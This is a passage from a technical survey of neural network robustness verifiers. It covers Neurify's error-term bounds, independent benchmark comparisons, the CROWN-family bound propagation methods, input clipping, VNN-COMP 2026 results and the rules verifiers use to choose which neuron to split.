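In the original method, every neuron has a lower and an upper function. According to Henriksen, later releases of both ReluVal and Neurify keep a single function per neuron, which follows the lower line at every overestimated node. The program also stores a constant for each earlier overestimated node. This is the amount by which the function would change if that node followed its upper line instead. The forward pass has three steps:

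1. For a weighted sum, apply the weights to the functions and to the constants. Add up the constants that belong to the same earlier node, so that opposite signs cancel.
2. For a neuron's smallest value l, take the function's minimum and add all negative constants. For its largest value u, take the maximum and add all positive ones.
3. If l < 0 < u, multiply the function and its constants by u/(u − l), the slope of both lines. Then store the gap between the lines, −ul/(u − l), as the constant for this node.

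Henriksen's example has one input x in [−1, 1] and a first neuron a = ReLU(x). The second layer has b = ReLU(a) and c = ReLU(−a), and the output is b + c. Since c is always 0, the output equals ReLU(x) and its true range is [0, 1].

| Neuron | Function and constants before the ReLU | Range | Function and constants after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | [−1, 1] | x/2; a: 1/2 |
| b | x/2; a: 1/2 | [−1/2, 1] | x/3; a: 1/3, b: 1/3 |
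| c | −x/2; a: −1/2 | [−1, 1/2] | −x/6; a: −1/6, c: 1/3 |
| Output | x/6; a: 1/6, b: 1/3, c: 1/3 | [−1/6, 1] | – |

The constant for a contributes 1/3 to the output through b and −1/6 through c, for a total of 1/6. With two functions per neuron, the contributions can't cancel this way, because the output's upper function uses a's upper line inside b and a's lower line inside c, although a can't lie on both lines at once.

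For the older method Henriksen gets [−1/4, 5/4], so both ends appear to tighten. But his calculation departs from Neurify's published rules in two places. In b, the upper function x/2 + 1/2 is never negative, so Neurify would keep it, whereas Henriksen relaxes it. In c, he adds 1/2 where the formula for the upper line gives 1/4. By the published rules the output lies between x/4 and x/4 + 3/4, which gives [−1/4, 1]. The error terms therefore improve only the lower end. (ReluVal's original constants do better than either method here, since they give exactly [0, 1].)

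In the earlier example of two neurons that share the pre-activation ReLU(x) + 1, the constants cancel, and the program computes the neurons' difference as exactly 0.

With error terms, the lower and upper lines at each neuron must be parallel because there is only one function to multiply, and this can loosen the bounds. For the neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) − 1/4, the two-function method bounds the output by [−3/16, 3/4], while the error-term method bounds it by [−3/8, 3/4]. In practice, however, Henriksen usually saw significantly better bounds with the error terms. He also points out that the error-term method is nearly identical to DeepZ and that both should produce the same output range.

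Anyone who runs a later release of ReluVal is therefore testing sloping lines with input bisection, and not the constants of the 2018 paper.

### Which neurons the program splits

The released Neurify splits nodes in fully connected networks layer by layer, so it can use the gradient to rank nodes only within a layer. This order may waste splits on neurons that barely affect the output, but it keeps the split conditions exact because no overestimated nodes remain in earlier layers.

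The convolutional MNIST network has two convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Neurify skips both and starts splitting at the first fully connected layer, which contains only 100 of the network's 4,804 ReLUs, so the search can split about 2% of them. If it splits all 100 without finding an answer, it stops and reports "underflow". The lemma Wang and colleagues use to establish completeness assumes that the search can split every overestimated node, so it doesn't apply to the released program on this network.

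Skipping layers also exposed an error in the split conditions. The code requires the neuron's single function to be above zero in one case and below zero in the other, and ignores the error constants. This is correct in fully connected networks, where the constants are zero by the time of the split, but not after skipped layers. Suppose the search splits a neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) − 1/4 while ReLU(x) is still unsplit. The neuron's function is x/2 − 1/4, so the code's negative case covers all x below 1/2 and sets the neuron's output to 0 there. At x = 0.4 the real output is 0.15. Neurify could miss a violation that depends on this output and report the property as proved.

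Henriksen added the missing constants before he ran his comparison, and noted that no official fix existed. If the 2018 experiments used the same faulty conditions, some of the roughly 60 proofs that splitting added on the convolutional network are invalid, even if the images are robust. At ε = 5 the corrected program proved 37 of 50 images robust (74%), compared with 86 of 100 in the Neurify paper. This difference hints that some of the original proofs were invalid, but the samples are too small to settle the matter.

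Neurify can round outwards when it converts a linear function into constants, but not during the matrix multiplications that produce the function, so a proof with a tiny margin is not strictly guaranteed to hold. The unmodified program also restarts its timer after the first forward pass, so its reported times leave that pass out. This matters only for cases that need little or no splitting. Henriksen removed the line that restarts the timer.

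Henriksen cites no file or log for his statement that the published ACAS Xu runs split inputs, so it remains unconfirmed.

### Neurify against VeriNet

Henriksen had an interest in the outcome of his comparison, since he had designed VeriNet to improve on Neurify, but he published his modified version of Neurify with every relevant change marked. The comparison also has an advantage over the group's own experiments. The two programs compute identical bounds before any split, so differences in speed must come from the search or from the quality of the code. VeriNet splits the most influential node in any layer, and it tries a short gradient search when the linear solver returns a spurious counterexample.

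Both programs ran on the MNIST networks from the Neurify paper, with a time limit of one hour per image. At radii 1 and 2, they decided nearly every image on the fully connected networks within seconds. The table shows the results for larger radii. The time ratio covers only images that both programs decided.

| ReLUs | ε | Images | VeriNet: proofs and violations | Neurify: proofs and violations | Neurify's time ÷ VeriNet's |
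|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5 | 100 | 73 and 27 | 73 and 27 | 12.1 |
| 48 | 10 | 100 | 24 and 76 | 24 and 76 | 28.4 |
| 48 | 15 | 100 | 8 and 92 | 8 and 92 | 27.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 78 and 22 | 78 and 22 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 25 and 71 | 27 and 69 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 15 | 99 | 4 and 89 | 4 and 86 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 47 | 26 and 6 | 27 and 5 | 5.7 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 49 | 0 and 14 | 0 and 14 | 3.4 |
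| 1,024 | 15 | 49 | 0 and 24 | 0 and 22 | 1.8 |

Most of the ratios lie between 5 and 30, but they combine proofs and violations, for which the results differ greatly. VeriNet found 454 violations in 9.66 seconds in total, all but one without splitting. Neurify found 444 in 6,023 seconds, about 620 times as long. Henriksen gets a factor of at least 3,977 by adding an hour for each of the nine violations on which Neurify timed out. Nearly all of this gap comes from the gradient search, so it is little evidence of how the bounds or splits compare.

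Henriksen reports that VeriNet was around ten times faster than Neurify at proofs on non-trivial images. Subtracting the time for violations from his totals leaves about 9,800 seconds for Neurify and 3,300 for VeriNet, a factor of only three. The discrepancy comes from one image, which took VeriNet 2,589 seconds and Neurify 1,066. Without it, the factor is about 12.

A faster search barely changed how many images the programs could prove robust. Across all five radii and three networks, Neurify proved 809 and VeriNet 806. Neurify was faster on four hard images, and VeriNet timed out on three of them. Henriksen's best guess is that these proofs require splitting almost every uncertain neuron. In that case, it helps to split neurons in the first layer first, because those splits also tighten the bounds in the second.

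Henriksen's results for the largest of these networks don't match the published ones. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues report proofs for 33 of 100 images at ε = 10 and for 27 at ε = 15. In Henriksen's tests, neither Neurify nor VeriNet proved any of 49 images at either radius. He had to reduce Neurify to seven and then four threads at these radii to keep it from running out of memory, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. The two sets of tests may have used different images or settings. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the published proofs at large radii are weak evidence for what the method can do on this network.

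On the convolutional network, VeriNet proved 43 of 50 images at ε = 5, six more than the corrected Neurify. In all of its undecided cases, Neurify ran out of neurons it could split before it reached the time limit. Splitting convolutional neurons helped only at this radius. At ε = 10 both programs proved one image, and at ε = 15 neither proved any.

Henriksen also tried Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on the network with 48 ReLUs. Marabou's standard mode timed out on several images at ε = 15. Its parallel mode, which splits inputs as well as neurons, was already timing out at ε = 5. Neurify was clearly faster than both, as expected on a network with 784 inputs and so few neurons.

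### Five verifiers on 79 networks

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, by König, Bosman and colleagues, reports a larger test by researchers who were not comparing Neurify with a tool of their own. In 2023, they ran five verifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user would, on 79 image classifiers from earlier work, checking 100 images on each. Every run had one processor core, 3 GB of memory and 3,600 seconds. The perturbation radius was 0.012 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

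Fifty of the networks use only ReLUs and no max-pooling, so all five verifiers should be able to handle them. Half of these classify MNIST digits and half classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, which gives 2,500 cases for each. Besides Neurify, VeriNet and Marabou, the group tested nnenum, which tracks the set of values that each layer can produce, and BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier by Bunel and others. A longer version of the study, by König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, also separates proofs from violations:

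| Verifier | MNIST: decided | MNIST: proofs | CIFAR: decided | CIFAR: proofs | CIFAR: decided by no other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,675 | 841 | 20 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 1,686 | 76 | 26 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 995 | 400 | 6 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 748 | 915 | 20 | 119 |
| BaB | 358 | 161 | 307 | 0 | 0 |

Neurify came fourth on MNIST and first on CIFAR, and neither position means quite what it seems to.

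On MNIST, Neurify left 1,629 cases undecided. It timed out on 452, ran out of memory on 177 and returned an error on 1,000. König and colleagues attribute these errors to the input format. Neurify accepts an image as an array with two or four dimensions, such as 1 × 784 or 1 × 1 × 28 × 28, but some of the networks require three, such as 1 × 28 × 28. The arrays hold the same numbers in each format, so the errors don't come from Neurify's bounds or splitting.

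Neurify decided 58% of the 1,500 cases that it could read. At the same rate on the rest, it would have decided about 1,450 in total, still far fewer than VeriNet and nnenum. This estimate is rough because the networks it could not read may be easier or harder.

On CIFAR, all five verifiers returned errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 cases, mostly because of unsupported network structures. Neurify decided 915 of the remaining 1,100, but 895 of those were violations and only 20 were proofs. The five verifiers together proved just 26 images robust, and nnenum proved all 26, so the 119 cases that only Neurify decided must all be violations. Neurify therefore ranks first because of the counterexamples it found, while nnenum has the most proofs even though it decided the fewest cases overall.

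Surprisingly, VeriNet found fewer violations here than Neurify, 821 against 895, although it was much faster in Henriksen's tests. The memory limit may be one reason, since VeriNet ran out of memory on 200 CIFAR cases and Neurify on 115, a difference larger than the gap in violations. König and colleagues also ran all five programs through the translation tool DNNV, and acknowledge that its version of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone release. But the single core probably hurt Neurify, which can search branches in parallel.

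The longer study repeats the test at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, with much the same result. Of 22,500 cases per dataset, Neurify decided 8,206 on MNIST and 8,173 on CIFAR, while VeriNet decided 15,800 on MNIST and 7,674 on CIFAR. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives the same counts for Neurify at ε = 0.012, so they come from the original runs rather than a new test of the program.

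The 2024 study also included three verifiers that run on graphics processors. Because this hardware costs more to rent, König and colleagues cut the time limit of these programs by a factor of 46.9 in one comparison, to about 77 seconds. One of them, BaDNB, still proved 86 CIFAR images robust, while Neurify had proved 20 in up to an hour. With these programs included, there were almost no CIFAR cases that only Neurify could decide.

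## How later verifiers compute bounds and check subproblems

Neurify bounds every neuron by linear functions of the inputs and uses a linear solver to check each subproblem. Verifiers of the 2020s still use such functions, but the leading ones compute them backward through the network rather than forward, and rarely call a solver in the main search.

VeriNet and Debona build directly on Neurify, but CROWN, which supplies the bounds in today's leading verifier, comes from another line of work. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN as a generalization of Fast-Lin. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues call CROWN a follow-up to Fast-Lin, which was concurrent with their own work. By 2020, Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, who had developed ReluVal and Neurify, were working with two of CROWN's developers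 on a new verifier.

### Passing bounds backwards

Neurify works forwards from the inputs and commits to its lines at each overestimated node before it knows how later layers will use that node. CROWN starts from the quantity it wants to bound. For an upper bound it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output with a positive weight by its upper line, and each one with a negative weight by its lower line.
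3. Write the pre-activations in these lines as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and add up the weights that belong to the same neuron.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, then take the largest value on the region.

To compute a lower bound, CROWN swaps the two lines. Each line depends on its neuron's range [l, u], so CROWN first runs the same procedure for the neurons in the earlier layers, treating each as if it were the output.

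The gain over Neurify's original method comes from step 3. In the earlier example, two neurons both have the pre-activation ReLU(x) + 1, with x in [−1, 1], and the output is their difference. Neurify's two functions per neuron bound the output by [−½, ½]. In CROWN's backward pass, ReLU(x) gets the weight 1 from one neuron and −1 from the other. These weights add up to 0 before CROWN has to choose a line to bound ReLU(x), so the result is exactly 0.

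For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a running time of order m²n³ for the backward method. A forward pass that keeps linear functions for every neuron takes about mn³ operations if there are also n inputs, so the backward method is slower by a factor that grows with depth.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists DeepPoly with CROWN as a backward method. The two methods are so similar that their results appear in a single column in later experiments.

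CROWN also sets each lower line's slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. On two large networks, this certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's parallel lines did, but took roughly twice as long. The backward pass also works for any other activation function that can be bounded between two lines, such as the S-shaped sigmoid.

The choice between slopes 0 and 1 is arbitrary when u = −l. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the rule as using slope 0 in this case, but the CROWN paper uses slope 1. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), slope 1 gives the exact range [−1, 0] instead of [−2, 0]. For ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), however, it gives the looser range [−2, 3] instead of [0, 3].

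### Optimizing the slope

Neurify's fixed lower slope, u/(u − l), is ½ in both of these networks, but the best slope is 1 in one and 0 in the other. No rule based only on l and u can give both, because every overestimated node has u = −l.

Xu and colleagues therefore let the program search for α, a method now called α-CROWN. Machine learning software can differentiate the backward pass, so the program can calculate how the bound changes with each slope α. It moves every α a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, brings any value that has left the interval from 0 to 1 back into it, and repeats. In the first example, the lower bound α − 2 has derivative 1, so α rises to 1. In the second, the lower bound −2α has derivative −2, so α falls to 0. The search can stop at any time because every slope it tries gives a valid bound.

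When the ranges [l, u] are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over Ehlers's triangles. Optimizing the slopes therefore recovers the tightness that Neurify lost by replacing each triangle's two lower lines with one.

It can do better than the linear program, because α also affects the ranges of later neurons. Let a = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and let the output be ReLU(a) − ReLU(a + 1), which is always −1. Neurify's slope of ½ gives a the lower bound −½, so the second-layer neuron ReLU(a) is treated as overestimated. A linear program built on the range [−½, 1] uses a triangle relaxation for that neuron, and its upper bound on the output is only −2/3. With α = 0, the lower bound on a rises to 0, so ReLU(a) no longer needs a relaxation and the upper bound on the output becomes exactly −1.

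An ordinary linear program can't make this improvement, because the problem stops being linear once l and u are variables. When Xu and colleagues optimized the bound on one problem over 200 steps, it soon became tighter than the bound from the initial linear program. A new linear program built on the improved ranges gave a bound only slightly tighter than the optimized one.

### What bound propagation forgets after a split

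A verifier that only propagates bounds can set a split ReLU to 0 or to its input, but it then maximizes over the network's whole input box and ignores the condition that defines the case. This problem did not show up in Neurify because of its solver.

Consider f = ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and the property f ≤ 0.2. The true maximum is 0. Splitting both neurons gives four cases:

| Case | Formula for f | Largest value on the whole box | Largest value in the case |
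|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 and x ≤ ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0 and x ≤ ½ | −x | 1 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0 and x ≥ ½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| x ≤ 0 and x ≥ ½ | x − ½ | ½ | no such input |

No neuron is left to split, but two cases still look unsafe, including one that contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of search is incomplete in general. They therefore call a linear solver when the bounds stop improving or no neurons are left to split.

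### One multiplier for each split

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for that fallback by including each split condition in the bound through a multiplier β. Its first author, Shiqi Wang, had also led the work on Neurify.

The network on the Neurify poster, ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y) with x and y in [0, 1], shows how. In the case 2x − 3y ≥ 0 the output is 3x + y. Over the whole box this reaches 4, while Neurify's solver, which knows the condition, finds the true maximum of 11/3. Now choose any β ≥ 0. Because 2x − 3y is not negative in this case, adding β times this quantity can't make the output smaller:

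3x + y ≤ 3x + y + β(2x − 3y) = (3 + 2β)x + (1 − 3β)y.

The right-hand side is linear and can be maximized over the box without any side condition. The maximum is at x = 1, with y = 1 as long as 1 − 3β is positive and y = 0 after that. The upper bound is therefore 4 − β up to β = ⅓ and 3 + 2β beyond it. It is lowest at β = ⅓, where it equals 11/3, which matches the solver's answer.

For a case with z ≤ 0, the verifier subtracts βz instead. (The paper derives lower bounds, so its signs are reversed.) Several splits simply add several terms. In the empty case of the table above, the conditions x ≤ 0 and x − ½ ≥ 0 turn the formula x − ½ into

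x − ½ − β₁x + β₂(x − ½).

With β₁ = 1 + β₂ this equals −½ − β₂/2, which falls without limit as β₂ grows. No real output can lie below every number, so the case must be empty and the verifier can discard it.

The term also works for deeper neurons, where Neurify's approach has to replace the split condition by a weaker one. Take the second-layer pre-activation z = ReLU(x) − ¼ and the case z ≤ 0, whose true region is x ≤ ¼. The condition in terms of Neurify's lower function only gives x ≤ ½. With a multiplier,

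x ≤ x − βz = x − β · ReLU(x) + β/4 ≤ (1 − αβ)x + β/4,

where the last step uses the lower line with slope α. Neurify's slope of ½ allows nothing better than x ≤ ½, at β = 2. With α = 1 and β = 1 the bound is x ≤ ¼, which is exact. The backward pass applies the condition at the neuron itself, before it relaxes the earlier layer, and can then choose the slope that suits it.

Wang and colleagues prove in *Beta-CROWN* that the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with Ehlers's triangles and all the split conditions, provided the neurons' ranges are fixed. They also prove that the search is complete without a linear solver.

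### Why this suits a graphics processor

Evaluating the bound for given α and β takes about as much work as one CROWN pass, which consists mostly of matrix multiplication, an operation graphics processors (GPUs) are built for. Subproblems of one property share the same weights and differ only in their splits, ranges and multipliers, so the verifier can process hundreds of them in one batch. Linear solvers are hard to parallelize in this way. They also normally have to run to completion, whereas any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a few optimization steps are often enough.

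*Beta-CROWN* reports tests on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. BaBSR is a search that solves a linear program for each subproblem. The other two programs in the table choose neurons by essentially the same rule, and *Fast and Complete* uses α-CROWN without multipliers. The figures are average times, shares of timeouts and average numbers of subproblems:

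| Network | BaBSR with linear programs | *Fast and Complete* | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s, 36%, 1,021 | 695 s, 17%, 119,523 | 226 s, 6%, 509,609 |
| Wide | 2,871 s, 49%, 813 | 496 s, 9%, 80,520 | 118 s, 3%, 217,691 |
| Deep | 2,751 s, 39%, 401 | 106 s, 1%, 2,455 | 6 s, 0%, 205 |

On the Base network, β-CROWN processed about 500 times as many subproblems as BaBSR in a tenth of the time. The time comparison understates the difference because it includes timeouts. If each timeout counts as an hour, the six timeouts account for 216 seconds of β-CROWN's 226-second average, and the other 94 properties took it about 11 seconds each. BaBSR took about 28 minutes for each of the 64 properties it settled.

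However, the comparison reflects differences in both method and hardware. The BaBSR times are those its developers reported, with its linear programs running on CPUs. *Fast and Complete* also ran on a GPU, so the gap between the last two columns, a factor of 3 to 17, is a better measure of how much the multipliers help.

### Shrinking the input region

Most implementations compute the ranges of hidden neurons once at the start, then tighten only the bound on the output. Updating all the ranges in every subproblem would help, but it takes too long. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) found a faster way to update them, using linear conditions that the search has already produced.

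The output bound is one source of such conditions. Neurify's upper function for f = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) on the square [−1, 1]² is x + 2. This proves the property f ≤ 2.5 for every input with x ≤ ½, so only the strip from x = ½ to x = 1 remains. There, both pre-activations have the range [−½, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. Their upper lines now have slope 0.8 and add up to 1.6x + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This second pass completes the proof without any split, whereas Neurify needed three final regions.

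The other source is neuron splits, which supply the same conditions on a neuron's lower and upper functions that VeriNet gives to its linear solver.

Clip-and-Verify uses the conditions in two ways. *Relaxed clipping* replaces the box by the smallest box that contains all inputs satisfying a condition. For x and y in [0, 1], the condition 2x − 3y ≥ 0 lowers the largest possible y from 1 to ⅔. The verifier then uses each neuron's stored linear functions to recompute its range over the smaller box. For a network with 6,244 neurons in its hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass.

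*Complete clipping* tightens the range of one neuron at a time over the exact region that a condition allows. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is y − x. Its maximum is 1 on the original box and ⅔ on the clipped one, but in the exact region it is 0, so this neuron needs no relaxation. To find such a maximum, Clip-and-Verify uses a multiplier again:

y − x + β(2x − 3y) = (2β − 1)x + (1 − 3β)y.

The bound can change direction only where one of the coefficients becomes zero, here at β = ⅓ and β = ½. Sorting these points therefore finds the best β exactly, without gradient steps. With several conditions, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations, and its average error was only slightly smaller (0.0007 compared with 0.00085).

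The next table shows the effect on three competition benchmarks for which α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the methods above, splits inputs. The benchmarks are ACAS Xu, lsnc (stability of neural network controllers), and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems). Each entry gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the verified cases.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
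|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 in 281 s | 2,557,715 in 150 s | 1,533,068 in 169 s |
| lsnc | 142,293,985 in 115 s | 66,412,652 in 98 s | 5,334,421 in 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 in 1,581 s | 2,300,894 in 1,166 s | 2,141,288 in 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removes 79% of the subproblems on ACAS Xu and 96% on lsnc, but it reduces the running time by much less, and on nn4sys the time nearly doubles. The times without clipping may come from different hardware, since the paper marks their row with a symbol it uses elsewhere for results taken from the 2024 competition.

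For neuron splitting, Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN with and without clipping on the same machine. Clipping raised the number of verified cases from 119 to 126 on one set of image networks and from 135 to 140 on another. The gain was clearest on a controller for a simulated drone, where complete clipping finished the proof in 29 hours, while verification with relaxed clipping or no clipping reached the three-day limit.

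### Testing candidates on the real network

Neurify tests the solver's candidate counterexamples on the real network, and VeriNet extends this test. When a candidate is spurious, VeriNet starts a short gradient search from it before splitting a neuron.

A gradient search from the point the solver returns can save a split, as a network with one hump shows. Let f = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1]. It rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the property f ≤ 0.9 is false. Neurify's upper bound on f is x + 1 − x = 1 everywhere, so the solver may return x = −1, where the real output is 0. But f increases from there towards x = 0, and a gradient search that gets within 0.1 of x = 0 finds a real violation.

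The gradient search can't prove anything, of course, and a missed violation costs only time.

The annual competition has since made checking candidates a rule. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers run every reported counterexample through a fixed version of the same software. The input must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output misses the violation condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Earlier competitions applied such a tolerance to the condition itself, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both be accepted as correct.

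### Rounding errors in proofs

An invalid proof is harder to expose in this way than a false counterexample. To guard against invalid proofs, the Neurify paper describes outward rounding (lower bounds down, upper bounds up) after every floating-point operation, but the released program omits it in matrix multiplications.

Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, only PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is described as floating-point sound, and only when it runs on a CPU. Fast matrix libraries normally round to the nearest floating-point number, so a verifier must account for the rounding error separately to provide strict guarantees.

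Research in 2025 showed that careful outward rounding does not guarantee how a deployed network behaves. The resulting bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic, but the deployed network also rounds, and its output depends on the precision and order of its operations. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in the addition. A verifier that subtracts the two large numbers first gets exactly 1 without rounding. The researchers built networks that exploit such differences and could mislead every verifier they tested.

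Rounding is unlikely to change the answer for ordinary networks and properties with a comfortable margin. The finding matters most when someone may have designed the network to deceive the verifier, or when the bound barely meets the limit. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in the competition, where even the reference output is rounded.

### Which verifiers lead in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2021, in 2025 and again in July 2026. In the main track of 2026, the best tool on each of 24 benchmarks received 100 points, for a possible total of 2,400. The table shows the first four tools and the one in ninth place:

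| Tool | Score | Proofs | Violations found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools propagate linear bounds on GPUs within a branch-and-bound search. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it includes α-CROWN-style slope optimization.

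Solvers haven't disappeared entirely. NeuralSAT still uses Gurobi for linear programs, and α,β-CROWN turns to exact integer programming on some smaller networks.

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that computes bounds without any splitting. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if all three fail. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap in proofs is because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks, but most of the harder proofs still depend on a search.

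## How later verifiers choose what to split

Later verifiers, like Neurify, split a ReLU at zero into its two linear cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this step as part of the branch-and-bound method behind tools such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou. The rule for choosing the ReLU has changed. Neurify ranks overestimated nodes by the output's gradient alone, while most of its successors estimate how much a split would tighten the output bound.

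### A large gradient with almost no error

Neurify's gradient score ignores how loose a relaxation is. To see how much work this can cost, add a third neuron to the earlier two-ReLU network:

f = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) + 2 · ReLU(w),

with x and y in [−1, 1] and w in [−0.01, 0.01]. The true maximum is 2.02, and the property to prove is f ≤ 2.55.

The gradient is 2 for w and 1 for each of the other two pre-activations, so Neurify's published rule splits w first. But the two lines bounding ReLU(w) are only 0.005 apart, so this relaxation can add at most 0.01 to the upper bound, while the lines for x + y are 1 apart.

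Splitting w leaves upper bounds of 3 and 3.02, compared with 3.02 before the split. Neurify then has to repeat the same three-region proof in both cases, for a total of six regions. If it splits x + y first, it needs only three regions and never has to split w. Each extra neuron like w doubles the number of regions needed under the gradient rule, so ten of them bring the total to 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072.

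### VeriNet and DeepSplit: measuring the error at the output

VeriNet replaces the gradient with the error itself, using the same error constants as later releases of Neurify. Let E(k, h) be node h's constant at the score for label k, let c be the right label, and let T be the set of rival labels that the search has not yet ruled out. The score in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* is

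score(h) = |T| · max(−E(c, h), 0) + the sum of max(E(t, h), 0) over all t in T.

A negative constant lowers the lower bound for the right label, which makes every rival harder to rule out, so VeriNet multiplies the constant by the number of rivals. A positive constant raises the upper bound for only one rival. In the three-neuron network, the constants at the output are 0.01 for w and 1 for the other two neurons, so this approach reverses the gradient's order.

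The score has a small flaw. If a node adds an error of 0.5 to the outputs for both the correct label and a rival, the errors cancel in the difference that VeriNet checks, but the node still scores 0.5.

VeriNet's paper presents the method as an extension of Neurify's. VeriNet's speedup over Neurify also comes from other differences between the programs, so it doesn't measure the effect of the score.

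Splitting an early neuron also tightens the relaxations of later ones, which VeriNet's score ignores. In DEEPSPLIT, Henriksen and Lomuscio add this indirect effect:

score(h) = direct(h) + the sum of share(h, n) · score(n) over all nodes n in later layers.

For robustness properties, the direct part equals VeriNet's score. The share estimates how much of n's relaxation error splitting h would remove. Neuron n no longer needs a relaxation once its upper bound falls to zero or its lower bound rises to zero, so the share is h's error constant at n divided by the bound it affects. Suppose n has range [−1, 0.6] and h adds 0.3 to its upper bound. Removing this error would bring the upper bound halfway to zero, so the share is ½. If n has a score of 2, this adds 1 to h's score. The program works backwards from the last hidden layer, so it scores n before h.

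Henriksen and Lomuscio tested this term on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. With it, their program solved 75 cases in 31.6 seconds and explored 8,643 branches on average. Without it, the same cases took 429.9 seconds and 174,040 branches, so the indirect effect made the program 13.6 times faster. When they switched off the backward computation, which gives better bounds, and kept only the error-term method, the program took 176 times as long and solved three fewer cases.

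Henriksen and Lomuscio describe the gradients in ReluVal and Neurify as closely related to the direct effect, and point out that neither program accounts for the indirect effect.

The formula can also rank inputs and neurons on the same scale. An input has no relaxation error, so its direct score is zero, but halving its range narrows the ranges of later neurons. In the original two-ReLU network, halving the range of x reduces the ranges of x + y and x − y from 4 to 3. Each reduction is ¼, so x scores ½, compared with 1 for either neuron. If x is the average of 392 pixels, halving the range of one pixel scores only 1/784. DeepSplit allows input splits only down to a preset depth, so that the search still ends after splitting the ReLUs.

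### BaBSR and its filtered variant

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, derived a similar score from a method for choosing which input to split. That method computes a quick bound for both halves of every possible cut and takes the cut with the best result. This would take too long for thousands of ReLUs, so their program BaBSR estimates the effect of every split in a single backward pass. They knew of Neurify's gradient ranking and reported that their own choice of neurons was much more successful.

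For an upper bound, let w be the weight of a neuron's ReLU in the backward pass and b the constant in its weighted sum. Let s = u/(u − l) be the slope of Neurify's lines and g = −ul/(u − l) the gap between them. Before the split, the neuron adds s · w · b + max(w, 0) · g to the constant part of the bound. Afterwards it adds 0 in the case where the ReLU is off and w · b in the case where it is on. BaBSR's score is the estimated improvement in the worse of the two cases:

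score = | s · w · b + max(w, 0) · g − max(0, w · b) |.

When b is zero and w is positive, this equals w · g, the weight times the relaxation error. In the three-neuron network it gives 0.01 and 1, the same as VeriNet's constants. The estimate is rough because it ignores how the new slope affects the terms from earlier layers.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, use such estimates only to draw up a shortlist. Their method, filtered smart branching (FSB), has two steps:

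1. In each layer, keep the neuron with the highest score and the one with the highest value of max(w, 0) · g, which BaBSR uses as a backup score.
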